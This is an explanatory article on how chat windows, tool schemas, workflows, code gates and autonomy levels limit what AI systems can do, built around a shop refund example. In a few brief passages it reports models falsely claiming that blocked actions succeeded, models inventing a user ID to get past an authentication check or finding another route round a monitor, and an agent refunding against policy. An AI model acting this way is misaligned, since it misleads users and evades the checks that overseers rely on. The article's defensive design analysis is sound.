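# How the interface to an AI system limits what it can do: chat windows, API schemas and workflow steps

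## What an interface to a model is, and what it can limit

The interface to an AI model is everything through which inputs reach the model and its outputs take effect. Examples include a chat window, an application programming interface (API) through which one program sends requests to another, the tools a developer connects to the model, and the model's place in a larger process. The same model can be used through all of these at once, and what it can do differs with each.

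A language model, the kind of AI behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, only produces output. If it writes "I have refunded your 40 dollars", no money moves unless another program reads that output and acts on it. The people who write that program decide which outputs count as instructions. Anthropic states in *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, that the model "never runs anything on its own".

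### From text to action

A model's text usually leads to an action through a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. A developer's program sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, which names one of the tools and supplies its inputs. The program runs its own code for that tool, then sends the result back to the model. Finally, the model writes a reply for the user or makes another call. One of OpenAI's example tools issues refunds for lost orders.

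Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values that an input or output may have. A refund tool's schema might require an order number as text and an amount as a number, and permit nothing else. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (Adamidis, Katrisioti et al., 2026), a paper on laboratory software, describes the schema as a contract between model and tool. If a call breaks the contract, the software rejects it before anything runs. Some providers enforce the format earlier, through constrained decoding, which blocks any next piece of text that would break the format. According to Anthropic's guide, the model receives the schema and the result, but never the tool's code.

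When a program repeats the exchange for as long as the model keeps making calls, the model becomes an agent, which chooses its own next steps and acts through tools. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) defines this formally. The agent's environment sets the available actions A and a rule for what the agent observes after each one. The agent is a function π(a | h) that gives the probability of each action a in A, given the history h of everything the agent has observed and done. A developer can change A and the observations by changing the interface, without changing π.

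Many developers now connect tools to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that presents each tool as a named function with a schema. A shop that describes its order system once in this format can serve agents from different makers. The project's blog reported that its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

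### A refund assistant in three forms

Suppose a shop wants a model's help with refunds.

A clerk pastes a customer's complaint into a chat window and asks the model what to do. The model may recommend a full refund, or it may misread the shop's policy. Either way, the clerk opens the payment system and decides whether to issue a refund.

Through a typed API, the shop gives the model a tool, refund(order_id, amount), and the code behind the tool rejects any amount over 50 dollars. If the model calls it with an order number and the amount 35, the customer gets 35 dollars and no clerk is involved. The limit applies to each call, so a model that makes six calls of 50 dollars pays out 300 dollars unless the code also keeps a running total. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values the program already has. If the customer has picked an order from a menu, the tool should be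 submit_refund() with no fields, and the program should supply the order number, which leaves the model to decide only whether to refund.

In a workflow, code sets the steps and their order, and calls the model at particular steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, which are directed by predefined code, from agents, which direct their own process. In the shop's workflow, step one receives the complaint and step two fetches the order. At step three, the model classifies the complaint as damaged, late, wrong item or other. Ordinary code then applies the shop's refund rules to that label, and either pays a refund or passes the case to a clerk. The model does not make payments, but if it labels a late parcel "damaged", the code pays the wrong refund.

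| Form of access | What the model can read | What it can choose | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | What the clerk types or pastes in | The wording of its advice | Nothing directly; the clerk may act on the advice |
| Typed API | The conversation, the tool's schema, the results of its calls | Whether to refund, which order, how much up to 50 dollars | The customer's money, without a clerk |
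| Workflow step | The complaint that arrives at step three | One of four labels | Which branch the code takes next |

Users can't reliably tell from the screen which form they are dealing with. An Anthropic article lists customer support as a natural job for agents, where the customer sees a chat window while tools behind it pull up order histories and issue refunds. The same article gives sorting refund requests as an example of a workflow.

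### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the range of actions open to a system through its tools and permissions, while autonomy is how far its designers let it act without its user's involvement. People often use the two words interchangeably, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses an example to show that they vary independently. An agent that can call only a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has a lot of agency but little autonomy.

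As the classifier at step three of a workflow, the refund assistant may run all night with no one watching, but it can only pick a label. As a support agent with access to payments, customer accounts and email, it can do far more, but it has less autonomy than the classifier if a clerk must approve every action.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision and define five levels of it by the user's role. Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes autonomy to the model, the user and the product together. The two views can be reconciled. For example, a developer can require a clerk to approve each refund, but the clerk decides how carefully to check it first.

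Anthropic also had Claude score 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents for risk and for autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Automated system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Risk is different from agency, and the scores are a model's judgements of single calls taken out of sequence, but they suggest that more autonomous actions are not necessarily more dangerous.

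### Four things an interface can limit

An interface can limit a model's inputs. A model cannot disclose a card number it never received, and the classifier at step three doesn't need one. But the model may also lack information it does need. For example, an assistant that cannot see the order history cannot tell whether the shop has already paid.

An interface can limit which actions are available to a model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a rule that denies an entire tool removes that tool from the model's input. An MCP server may return a shorter list of tools to a caller with fewer permissions. A schema can also limit the values that a single action accepts. OpenAI warns against giving a light-switch tool separate "on" and "off" fields, because the schema would then accept a call that sets both.

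The order of actions also matters, because two calls that are each harmless may do damage in the wrong sequence. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer asked a shop's agent to return a camera. The agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details to someone it had not identified, even though a second language model was checking the agent's output against written policy. The paper's system, Agent-C, records every call and allows the order lookup only if an earlier call has found the customer by email and that customer owns the order.

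Finally, an interface can prevent effects that a person has not consented to. It usually does this with a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a single action before it runs. Since July 2026, an MCP server has been able to respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation. The calling program then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but only recommends that a human be able to deny a call.

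### Limits in code and limits in the prompt

A developer can enforce any of these limits in code or only request it in the prompt. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives an early example of the second approach, a chatbot meant to answer only questions about mathematics. The application places each question after a few sample exchanges, including one in which the chatbot declines a question about the 1996 US presidential election. The developer hopes the model will follow these examples, but the prompt cannot force it to.

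In a test by Kamath and colleagues, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) said that a shop's refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund anyway. Across all the retail and airline tasks, Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% for conformance to policy and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 83.7%. With Agent-C checking every call, both reached 100% and also completed more tasks (Sonnet 4.5 rose from 71.8% to 75.2%). The 100% follows from Agent-C's design, since it blocks any call that breaks a rule it holds, but it would not enforce a rule that nobody had translated into code.

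A gate is code that stands between the model and an action and can refuse the action. The conversation can continue after a refusal. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wants a refund of $989.70 on a Mastercard. The gate checks the proposed refund against the order's payment record, finds that the customer paid by gift card, and returns the call to the model for revision. The model explains the policy, and the customer complains but then accepts a refund to the gift card. Such checks can also be fast. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a median server time of 0.19 milliseconds per authorization in an airline test with 32 agents running at once.

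A gate on a model's actions does not limit what the model says. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 current models in simulated business systems, behind a gateway that let them read records but blocked every change. In most tasks the gateway's response also included an explicit statement that nothing had been changed. Of 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 290 contained a false claim about an action or a record, typically that a blocked change had gone through. In one task the user asked for a note on a patient's ticket and a message telling the clinic that the record was up to date. The gateway blocked the note, so a model that still sent the message misinformed the clinic. Similarly, a refund assistant that cannot issue unauthorized refunds can still promise a customer money that the shop will not pay.

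### Whom a limit binds

An interface limit binds only people who have no other way to reach the model. Suppose the shop's app confines its assistant to questions about orders. That restriction is in the shop's software, so it applies to customers who use the app but not to a developer with a key to the model provider's API. The developer can write new instructions and connect other tools, subject only to the provider's rules. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, also escapes the provider's rules and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. None of these people gains access to the shop's money. The 50-dollar ceiling protects the payment system whichever model calls it, as long as every call has to pass through the shop's code.

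Shevlane's "structured access" is the best-known early statement of this point. In 2022, much of the debate was about what developers should publish, such as the weights, the code or a description of the method. Shevlane argued that a model is a tool as well as a piece of information, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. This takes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading example. Approved users reached it through a web page or an API, and OpenAI banned uses such as spam, watched for violations and could cut off an account.

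Withholding part of the information works much less well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. A developer can withdraw a capability from an online service if it turns out to be harmful, but cannot take back a released file.

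One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that run the service. Shevlane acknowledged this concern and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. He argued that open release, by contrast, gives each user freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes up the idea of outside control, with regulators rather than developers administering tiers of access that depend on the user's purpose.

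Shevlane had human users in mind, but a model with tools may also have a second route to something that one tool restricts. Claude Code can restrict its web-fetching tool to approved sites, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that a model with a command line, where it types commands as text, can still reach any address with ordinary download commands. Course slides from UT Austin therefore recommend boundaries that the operating system enforces, which hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

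### Four views

People who build and study AI systems disagree about where to put the limits. Adamidis and colleagues would put them in code, so that the model picks a tool and its settings and fixed software does the rest. Feng, McDonald and Zhang want developers to choose deliberately how much the user directs, approves or merely watches. Others would give agents wide access and have software check each action, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's "auto mode", where a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. A fourth group expects interface limits to loosen regardless of what anyone recommends, because a narrow interface prevents more useful work as models become more capable.

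## The view that limits belong in code between the model and its actions

On this view, a model may propose an action, but ordinary software determines whether it happens. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so instructions can make mistakes rarer but cannot rule them out. The shop's 50-dollar check applies the same limit whatever the conversation contained. If the model requests a 500-dollar refund, the code blocks it, whether the model misread the order, invented the number or was swayed by a pushy customer.

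Such a limit also keeps working when the model is replaced. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, attribute unsafe actions by business assistants more to architecture than to model quality. They replaced the model behind their system by editing one configuration value, and the permission, validation and confirmation checks worked as before. Most businesses already have the rules they need, because the software their staff use every day enforces limits such as who may refund what.

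### A refund through a typed action contract

A typed action contract is a schema for one action together with its permissions, validation rules and execution code. Sohail and Haider wrote contracts of this kind for an application that manages clients, tasks and invoices. A shop's contract for refunds might look like this:

| Part of the contract | For a refund |
|---|---|
| Name and description | issue_refund: return money to a customer for one order |
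| Input schema | Customer, item, amount as a number, reason from a fixed list |
| Permission | The signed-in member of staff may issue refunds |
| Validation | No more than 50 dollars, and no more than the customer paid |
| Execution | The refund function that the shop's ordinary staff screens already use |

Suppose a clerk, Priya, types: "Refund Maria Lopez 35 dollars for the broken lamp."

Before the model starts work, the shop's application tests every registered action against Priya's account and gives the model only the ones she may use. If a permission test crashes, the application leaves that action out. Priya may issue refunds but may not delete customer accounts, so the model never receives a delete action. In one of Sohail and Haider's tests, a user with restricted rights asked the model to create a client record. The model had received three of the six registered actions, not including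 the one for creating clients. It replied that it did not have that capability yet, and the server received no request.

The model now proposes issue_refund with the name, the item, the amount and the reason "damaged". The code checks Priya's permission again, in case her role has changed, and validates the proposal against the schema. If the amount is missing, the code returns an error identifying the missing field, and the model can ask Priya for it. Sohail and Haider derive the model's schema from the same definition that the application uses to validate its ordinary forms, so the two cannot become inconsistent.

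Next the code applies the shop's rules. The amount is under 50 dollars, but the code cannot yet compare it with what the customer paid, because the shop has two customers named Maria Lopez. The code returns both, with details that tell them apart, rather than picking the likelier one, and the model prompts Priya to choose. After she chooses, the code looks up the order, finds that this Maria Lopez paid 42 dollars for the lamp, and lets the proposal through.

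The shop requires confirmation for anything that moves money, so the application holds the refund and shows Priya the exact amount, customer and order. She can approve or cancel it, and her approval counts only in the conversation that produced the request. If she approves, the shop's existing refund function makes the payment, with the same authorization checks and records as if she had used the normal screen. The model has no direct access to the payment system or the database and gets back only a short result.

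Most of these checks don't depend on what Priya meant, but choosing between the two customers does, since a refund to either might satisfy every rule the shop has.

### The Bounded Autonomy trial

Sohail and Haider tested their system on 25 scenarios. Six were routine, and they designed most of the others to provoke a particular failure. Some users asked for things they had no permission to do, left out necessary details, or gave a name that several clients shared. Others asked for several actions at once or for a record in another team's workspace.

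Sohail and Haider ran each scenario once with the full system and once with three protections off. Without them, the model received every action regardless of the user's permissions, the code skipped validation, and the software approved multi-step plans by itself in under 10 milliseconds. Both versions used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that was already old. A third condition, manual work, is only a reference point. Its timings come from industry figures, and Sohail and Haider credit it with 25 successes out of 25.

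| | Full system | Protections off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes to records | 0 | 2 |
| Completed with ambiguous names | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Completed with several steps | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Completed routine tasks | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Average time per routine action | about 6.0 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

Even with the protections off, the application's server rejected every unauthorized action and every attempt to reach another workspace. It accepted two harmful changes. In one, the model attached a note to the wrong client, and in the other it applied incorrect data to a client it had misidentified. Both passed the server's checks because the user had permission, the workspace was right and the data fitted the schema. One ambiguous request was to update "John's" phone number in a workspace with three Johns. Without the protections, the system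 chose the wrong John and reported success, while the full system listed all three and asked which one the user meant.

More surprisingly, the stripped system completed fewer tasks. Sohail and Haider had predicted that the checks would slow the system a little and add some extra turns. The checks added about 1.5 seconds per action, but they also gave the model better information when something went wrong. When a user asked to create a client record for "Acme", the full system returned an error listing email and phone as missing. The model requested them from the user and completed the task after one further exchange. The stripped system returned only "Failed to create client", so the model guessed the values and succeeded on the third attempt. Sohail and Haider count this as a completed task, although a guessed phone number that the server accepts may still be wrong.

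All the multi-step tasks failed without confirmation. Sohail and Haider attribute the failures to the model sending its actions in rapid succession, and say the pause for approval gave the work a structure it otherwise lacked. But an invoice for a new client can't be created until the client's record exists, so code that waited for each action to finish before starting the next might have helped just as much, with no person involved. The trial's results fit both explanations.

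The trial is therefore weaker evidence against giving models freedom than Sohail and Haider suggest when they write that more freedom "produced more failure". The server's rules applied in both conditions. The stripped system lost both protection and good error messages, and a developer could give a model wide access and still tell it which fields are missing. Sohail and Haider switched off all three protections together and left testing them separately to future work.

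The sample is also small. The full system did better on all six tasks where the outcomes differed, which is some evidence of a real effect. Making no unsafe changes in 25 runs is much weaker evidence of safety. A system that acted unsafely in one of every nine such scenarios would still get through 25 of them without an unsafe change about 5% of the time, since (8/9)^25 ≈ 0.05. Sohail and Haider also built the system, wrote the scenarios and defined success, all within one application. They point out that a more capable model might send fewer malformed requests, which would shrink the gap in completion.

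They have a good answer to the complaint about sample size for some of the protections. If the code removes an action from the list, repeating the test will not bring it back, just as rerunning a type checker does not change whether a program compiles. This applies to permission filtering, provided the code has no bugs, but not to ambiguous requests, where the full system asked for clarification in only three of four cases.

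### What a gate can and cannot enforce

Computer scientists worked out the limits of such checks well before language models existed. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and much of the protection inside operating systems work this way. He proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are policies requiring that some bad thing never happens.

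The formal definition shows why. A set G of acceptable executions is a safety property if, for every execution σ not in G, there is some i such that its first i steps, σ[..i], followed by any continuation τ, are also not in G. Every violation therefore happens at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A gate needs such a step because it must accept or refuse each step based only on the steps so far.

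"Never pay a refund before identifying the customer" is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite point, the payment. "Every customer who is owed a refund gets one" is not a safety property, because the refund could still come however long the customer has waited. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than delivering the service, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing. Adding a deadline in days makes the violation definite, but the monitor still cannot enforce the deadline because it cannot stop time from passing.

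A gate that can only block actions therefore prevents wrong actions but not omissions. It can block a refund to the wrong customer, but it can't make the assistant issue a refund it forgot. A gate that blocked everything would satisfy every safety rule the shop could write, which is a good reason to report completed tasks alongside unsafe ones, as Sohail and Haider did.

To enforce rules about the order of actions, the gate has to keep track of earlier ones. Schneider models this with a state machine, which has a set of states, a starting state, and a transition function that takes the current state and the next action and returns the states that may follow. If the function returns none, the monitor stops the program. In his example, the machine starts in a "no file read" state, where sending messages is allowed. Reading a file moves it to a second state, which has no transition for sending.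 A shop can use the same two-state design to forbid refunds until it has checked the customer's identity. *VIGIL* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by testing each policy against the whole recorded sequence of actions, as Agent-C does for shop and airline tasks.

The proof assumes that the monitor sees every relevant action and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has found every way to send one, some of which are "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

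Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that the limit on omissions applies only to monitors that can only accept an action or halt the program. A monitor that can also suppress and insert actions can enforce more. One example is a rule that any program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions while the program runs as if they had been carried out. It releases them when the program performs the audit, so none of them take effect if the audit never happens.

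This works only for actions that can wait. A monitor cannot report an email as sent without sending it if the program needs the reply to continue, and it cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. Software that inserted refunds a refund assistant had missed would also have to recognize when a refund was due, and the shop wanted the model to make that judgement.

A monitor that sees only one run at a time cannot enforce some policies. Whether a program leaks a secret, for example, depends on how its output would have differed if the secret had been different. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this point to agents. It argues that actions approved separately can be unsafe together, and that a monitor cannot enforce rules about purpose that depend on comparing runs. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), rates runtime monitors as the best available combination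 of practicality and demonstrated benefit, but notes that their guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. It also describes models that invented a user ID to get past an authentication check, or found another unsafe route after a monitor blocked the direct one.

### Putting the order of steps in code

Code can prevent omissions more reliably by starting the steps itself. In a workflow, the program fetches the order every time because that step doesn't depend on a model's choice. Anthropic distinguished workflows from agents in December 2024, recommending workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

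The simplest pattern in Anthropic's article is a chain, where each model call works on the previous call's output and code can check that output between calls. For a refund request, one call might extract the order number from the complaint, code might confirm that the order exists, and a second call might draft the reply. Splitting the work this way makes each call's task easier but makes the customer wait a little longer.

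Routing sorts messages by kind, much as the shop's workflow sorts complaints. Code can then send each kind, such as a general question or a refund request, to its own prompt and tools. The model that answers general questions doesn't need a refund tool, so a misunderstanding there can't trigger a refund. Anthropic recommends routing only where the sorting is accurate, because every later step depends on it.

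Real refunds also involve waiting and returning to earlier steps, which a straight chain handles badly but a state machine can represent. A case might be "waiting for photo", "under review", "approved" or "paid", and the code lists the permitted moves between these states. The model can read the customer's message and suggest a move, but the code doesn't allow a direct move from "waiting for photo" to "paid". Once a case is approved, the code can make the payment without calling the model again.

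In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for the strongest version of this position, that loops, order and stopping should never depend on a model's sampled output when the structure of a task is known. In their example, a program must fetch eight web pages, summarize each one and write a report. A model in charge of the whole job may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. If a three-line loop controls the fetching instead, it visits all eight pages, and the model only has to write the summaries.

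Long tasks make the problem worse. If a model makes each control decision correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets n decisions in a row right with probability p^n. At 99% per decision, it gets through 100 decisions without an error about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so about 90% of the time. A better model therefore helps a great deal but never reaches the certainty of a loop written in code. The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its mistakes and goes back, but Qi and colleagues reply that the decision to go back is itself sampled from the model.

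They make the same objection to schemas. A schema can force the model to name its next step in the right format, but the step may still be wrong. They consider written instructions no more reliable. One of their agents had a list of rules for adding a feature to a program, including naming conventions and procedural rules such as running the linter (a tool that checks code for errors) before saving changes. They report that models tend to stop following the procedural rules first, because those rules require keeping track of progress through the task.

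Qi and colleagues allow an open-ended job, such as looking for security flaws, to run as a loop rather than a rigid pipeline. The model chooses what to examine next, while the program sets the maximum number of steps and decides when to stop. The program also controls what the model reads. Each call receives the full history of the calls that led to it but only a short summary of finished side tasks, so the input grows with the depth of the task, not the total number of steps.

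Qi and colleagues tested a program-led agent on three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real computer desktop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded on 86.8% of tasks in at most 15 steps. The same model running its own loop scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps, and the best earlier system scored 80.4%. The results show that a program-led design can compete with the best agents on such tasks. They do not establish that the design caused the higher score, because Qi and colleagues took the other scores from a public leaderboard and did not test their own agent with the model in charge of the loop.

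Parmar (2026), in *Separating Intelligence from Execution*, removes the model from the running process. An agent explores the available tools once and writes a blueprint, a file that lists the calls to make, and ordinary software then runs the blueprint as often as needed. Parmar used this to copy the state of a large computing cluster into a database, a 67-step job that finished in under 45 seconds. Designing the blueprint took about 54,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and each later run took about 150. Parmar claims a saving of over 99% compared with the roughly 1.25 million tokens used by an agent that does the whole job afresh each time, but the 1.25 million is an estimate based on assumed token use per step.

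The blueprint language has loops and parallel steps but no "if", because Parmar thinks branching calls for the agent's judgement. The language suits a nightly copying job much better than handling refunds, where the next step depends on the complaint. If a blueprint is wrong, the software repeats the mistake on every run, although a person can read the blueprint before the first run.

Code that limits an AI system's actions needs a separate rule for when to stop. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that began asking each other for clarification in late 2025 and continued for eleven days, at a cost of 47,000 dollars. A gate that judged each message separately would probably have let them all through, because the harm came from the number of messages.

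Ye and Tan's contracts therefore include budgets and a time limit as well as the usual schemas. For each resource i, such as tokens, tool calls or money, the contract sets a budget b_i and the software tracks consumption c_i. The contract ends as soon as any c_i reaches b_i or the time runs out, whether or not the agent has finished its task. If an agent hands work to others, the budgets it gives them cannot add up to more than its own. A shop could close the gap in its 50-dollar ceiling the same way, by giving the assistant a daily refund budget that six separate payments would exhaust. Ye and Tan report that contracts cut token use in iterative work by 90% in their experiments.

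### Typed tools for scientific instruments

Laboratories have a different reason to put the work in code. Scientists need to get the same result each time they analyze the same data. Adamidis and colleagues built tools for two laboratory instruments that use fixed code to compute results from the data. The model chooses a tool and its settings, so the same choices on the same data always give the same result.

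One of the tools analyses photoluminescence, the light a material gives off after a laser or lamp excites it. Adamidis and colleagues gave their own system and three commercial ones the same file and the same plain-language request, four times each. The request included finding the exponent b in I = aP^b, which describes how the brightness I grows with the power P of the light source. Their tool returned 1.025 every time. GPT-5.5 gave values from 0.899 to 1.000, found one peak in the first run and two in the others, and changed how it subtracted the background. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 1.001 and 1.025 but usually analysed the wrong feature of the spectrum. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed a unit conversion and produced no valid result.

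The typed tool had an important advantage in the comparison because it contained the researcher's whole procedure, whereas the commercial systems received a short request and had to choose a procedure themselves. A model might have varied less if its instructions had included the full procedure, or if it had saved its first script and reused it. The study used one dataset, and the paper does not claim that models which write their own analysis code can never produce reproducible results.

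Repeatable results can also be wrong. The first version of the tool used the wrong peak shape and the wrong threshold for an acceptable fit, and it would have repeated those errors on every run. The developers found these errors by putting thirty questions to the doctoral student whose method they were copying. Seven of her answers contradicted what they had built. After the corrections, the tool's exponent matched her manual result to within 0.02, and an analysis that had taken her about two weeks took minutes.

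Those corrections took the most work. Adamidis and colleagues estimate that programming a new tool takes about an hour and the interviews take no more than three half-hour sessions, but the researcher then has to run the tool on real data and find what is wrong with it. Sohail and Haider had similar trouble with their business contracts. One contract lacked default values for two fields, and the system rejected five requests in a row before they fixed it.

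Nobody can write such code for a task that nobody yet knows how to do. Adamidis and colleagues see little benefit from typed tools when a researcher is still trying out methods. Qi and colleagues accept that putting the model in charge may work better for research with no known stages, and Sohail and Haider say that contracts fit poorly where the available actions change quickly or are hard to define in advance.

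## The view that the user should hold control through the screen

In much everyday work, nobody can write the rules in advance, because the right action depends on what people want, and that may only become clear once the work has started. A shop's code can check that a refund is under 50 dollars, but it can't determine whether a regular customer with a broken lamp would rather have a new lamp than a refund. On this view, the person using the system should make such decisions through the screen.

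The argument depends on distinguishing autonomy from both capability and agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that capability influences autonomy, but argues that better models do not automatically make agents more autonomous, because a developer still has to decide to let the agent do more on its own.

### Levels of automation and the 1997 debate

Engineers worked on this question long before language models. In a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT included a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

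Neighbouring levels can differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it. If Priya, the shop's clerk, goes to lunch without looking at her screen, a refund waits for her approval at level 5 but goes out without it at level 6.

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated whether software should act for its users. Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, his name for interfaces in which people act on visible objects and immediately see the result, such as by dragging a file into a folder. He argued that these interfaces are predictable and leave the user responsible for the outcome. Maes replied that people faced more information and more tasks than they could manage themselves,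 so they would have to delegate some of the work to software agents.

Maes thought users could delegate tasks without giving up control. An email assistant she described in 1994 learned by observing how its user handled messages, and the user set two confidence thresholds. The assistant suggested an action when its confidence was above the lower threshold and acted without asking when it was above the higher one. Maes also saw agents as an addition to direct manipulation rather than a replacement for it.

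A chat window connected to tools is closer to what Maes had in mind, since the user states a goal and may never see the records that change. Editable plans, approval buttons and activity logs restore some of the visibility that Shneiderman wanted.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define their five levels by what the user does: operate, collaborate, consult, approve or observe. Suppose Priya writes to an assistant, "Sort out Maria Lopez's complaint about her lamp." At every level, the assistant has the same model and the same tools, which let it read the complaint, look up the order, refund up to 50 dollars and email the customer.

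At level 1, Priya is the operator. She opens the complaint, checks the order and decides what the shop owes. The assistant helps when she asks, perhaps through a "summarize" button next to a long email thread. It may also suggest a refund unprompted, but it pays one only if she agrees. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think this arrangement suits experts doing high-stakes work and people who are still learning. A new clerk, for example, learns the shop's policy by working out each refund.

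At level 2, Priya is a collaborator and shares the work with the assistant. The assistant drafts a plan to check the order, ask Maria for a photo, refund 35 dollars and email her. Priya edits the plan directly. She deletes the request for a photo, because Maria has already sent one, and decides to write the email herself. While she writes, she can follow the assistant's progress and take over its part if it gets stuck searching the same records.

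At level 3, the assistant takes the lead and Priya becomes a consultant. It asks her about things she is likely to know, such as whether Maria would prefer a replacement. She can pause it, comment on its plan or ask it to redo a step, but she may not be able to edit the plan or take over. If she comments, "Don't refund anything until the courier replies," the assistant writes a new plan, and she has to check that the new plan does what she meant.

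The approver's role, at level 4, is more passive. Before the assistant starts, Priya chooses which actions need her approval, such as any payment. The assistant shows her a plan but does not ask for her opinion of it. It then decides to refund 35 dollars to Maria's original card and stops at a screen with two buttons, approve and reject. A level 3 assistant would have asked Priya what Maria should get. The level 4 assistant also stops when it cannot continue alone, for instance because it lacks a password.

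This saves time when a job involves many small, low-stakes decisions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang worry that users who have stopped paying attention will approve actions without thinking. How often people catch the dangerous ones is an empirical question. They also point out that the agent may not reliably recognize which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The shop can avoid that problem for payments by having code trigger the approval prompt, but it is harder to write a rule that picks out an email Maria would find insulting.

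At level 5, Priya only observes. The assistant deals with complaints as they arrive, and she can read a log of its actions. Her only control is an emergency switch, which stops all of the assistant's activity, including its work for every other customer, and cannot recover money the shop has already paid. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, where a refund goes ahead unless Priya objects in time, would fall between approving and observing.

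The 50-dollar ceiling holds at every level because it is in the payment code, not on Priya's screen. A shop can therefore adopt this view and keep the limits that Sohail and Haider recommend. Moving from level 1 to level 5 changes the assistant's autonomy but not its agency.

The shop also has to ask who the user is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be a person or another AI agent. If Maria asks the assistant for the refund herself, she is the user. An approval button on her screen may protect her from a refund to the wrong card, but it doesn't protect the shop from an excessive claim. If another agent makes the request, that agent may also approve the refund, with no person involved. Control through the screen works best when the user is a person who would bear the cost of a mistake, or who answers to someone who would.

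### What each part of the screen restricts

A free-text chat box lets a user type any request, and the consequences depend on the tools behind it. In an ordinary chat, the model at least stops after each reply and waits for the next message. ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user, accepts factual questions and instructions to buy something in the same box. It asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Even so, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, warns that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

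A form with fixed fields restricts what the user can ask for. If a refund form offers only a menu of orders and a list of reasons, users can't use it to ask to delete an account. Fixed fields also make the model's inputs more uniform, although a box for "other details" still lets users enter any text.

But a form does not limit what an agent does after someone submits it. In HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, users fill in fields in a prompt template instead of writing code. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically when data changes can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues rate those agents at level 5 and ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4. The limits on a Breeze agent come from its tool permissions and its users' roles.

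An editable plan lets the user restrict the work before it starts, but two programs can look identical on Priya's screen and enforce her edits differently. If code carries out the plan one step at a time, a step that she deletes cannot happen. If the program only adds the edited plan to the model's input, the model might still carry out the deleted step.

A permission prompt covers a single action. Priya can check the amount, the customer and the card, but she may not notice that this is the sixth refund to the same address unless the prompt includes the history. Products also differ in which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues found that three command-line agents require confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, while four browser agents require it only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

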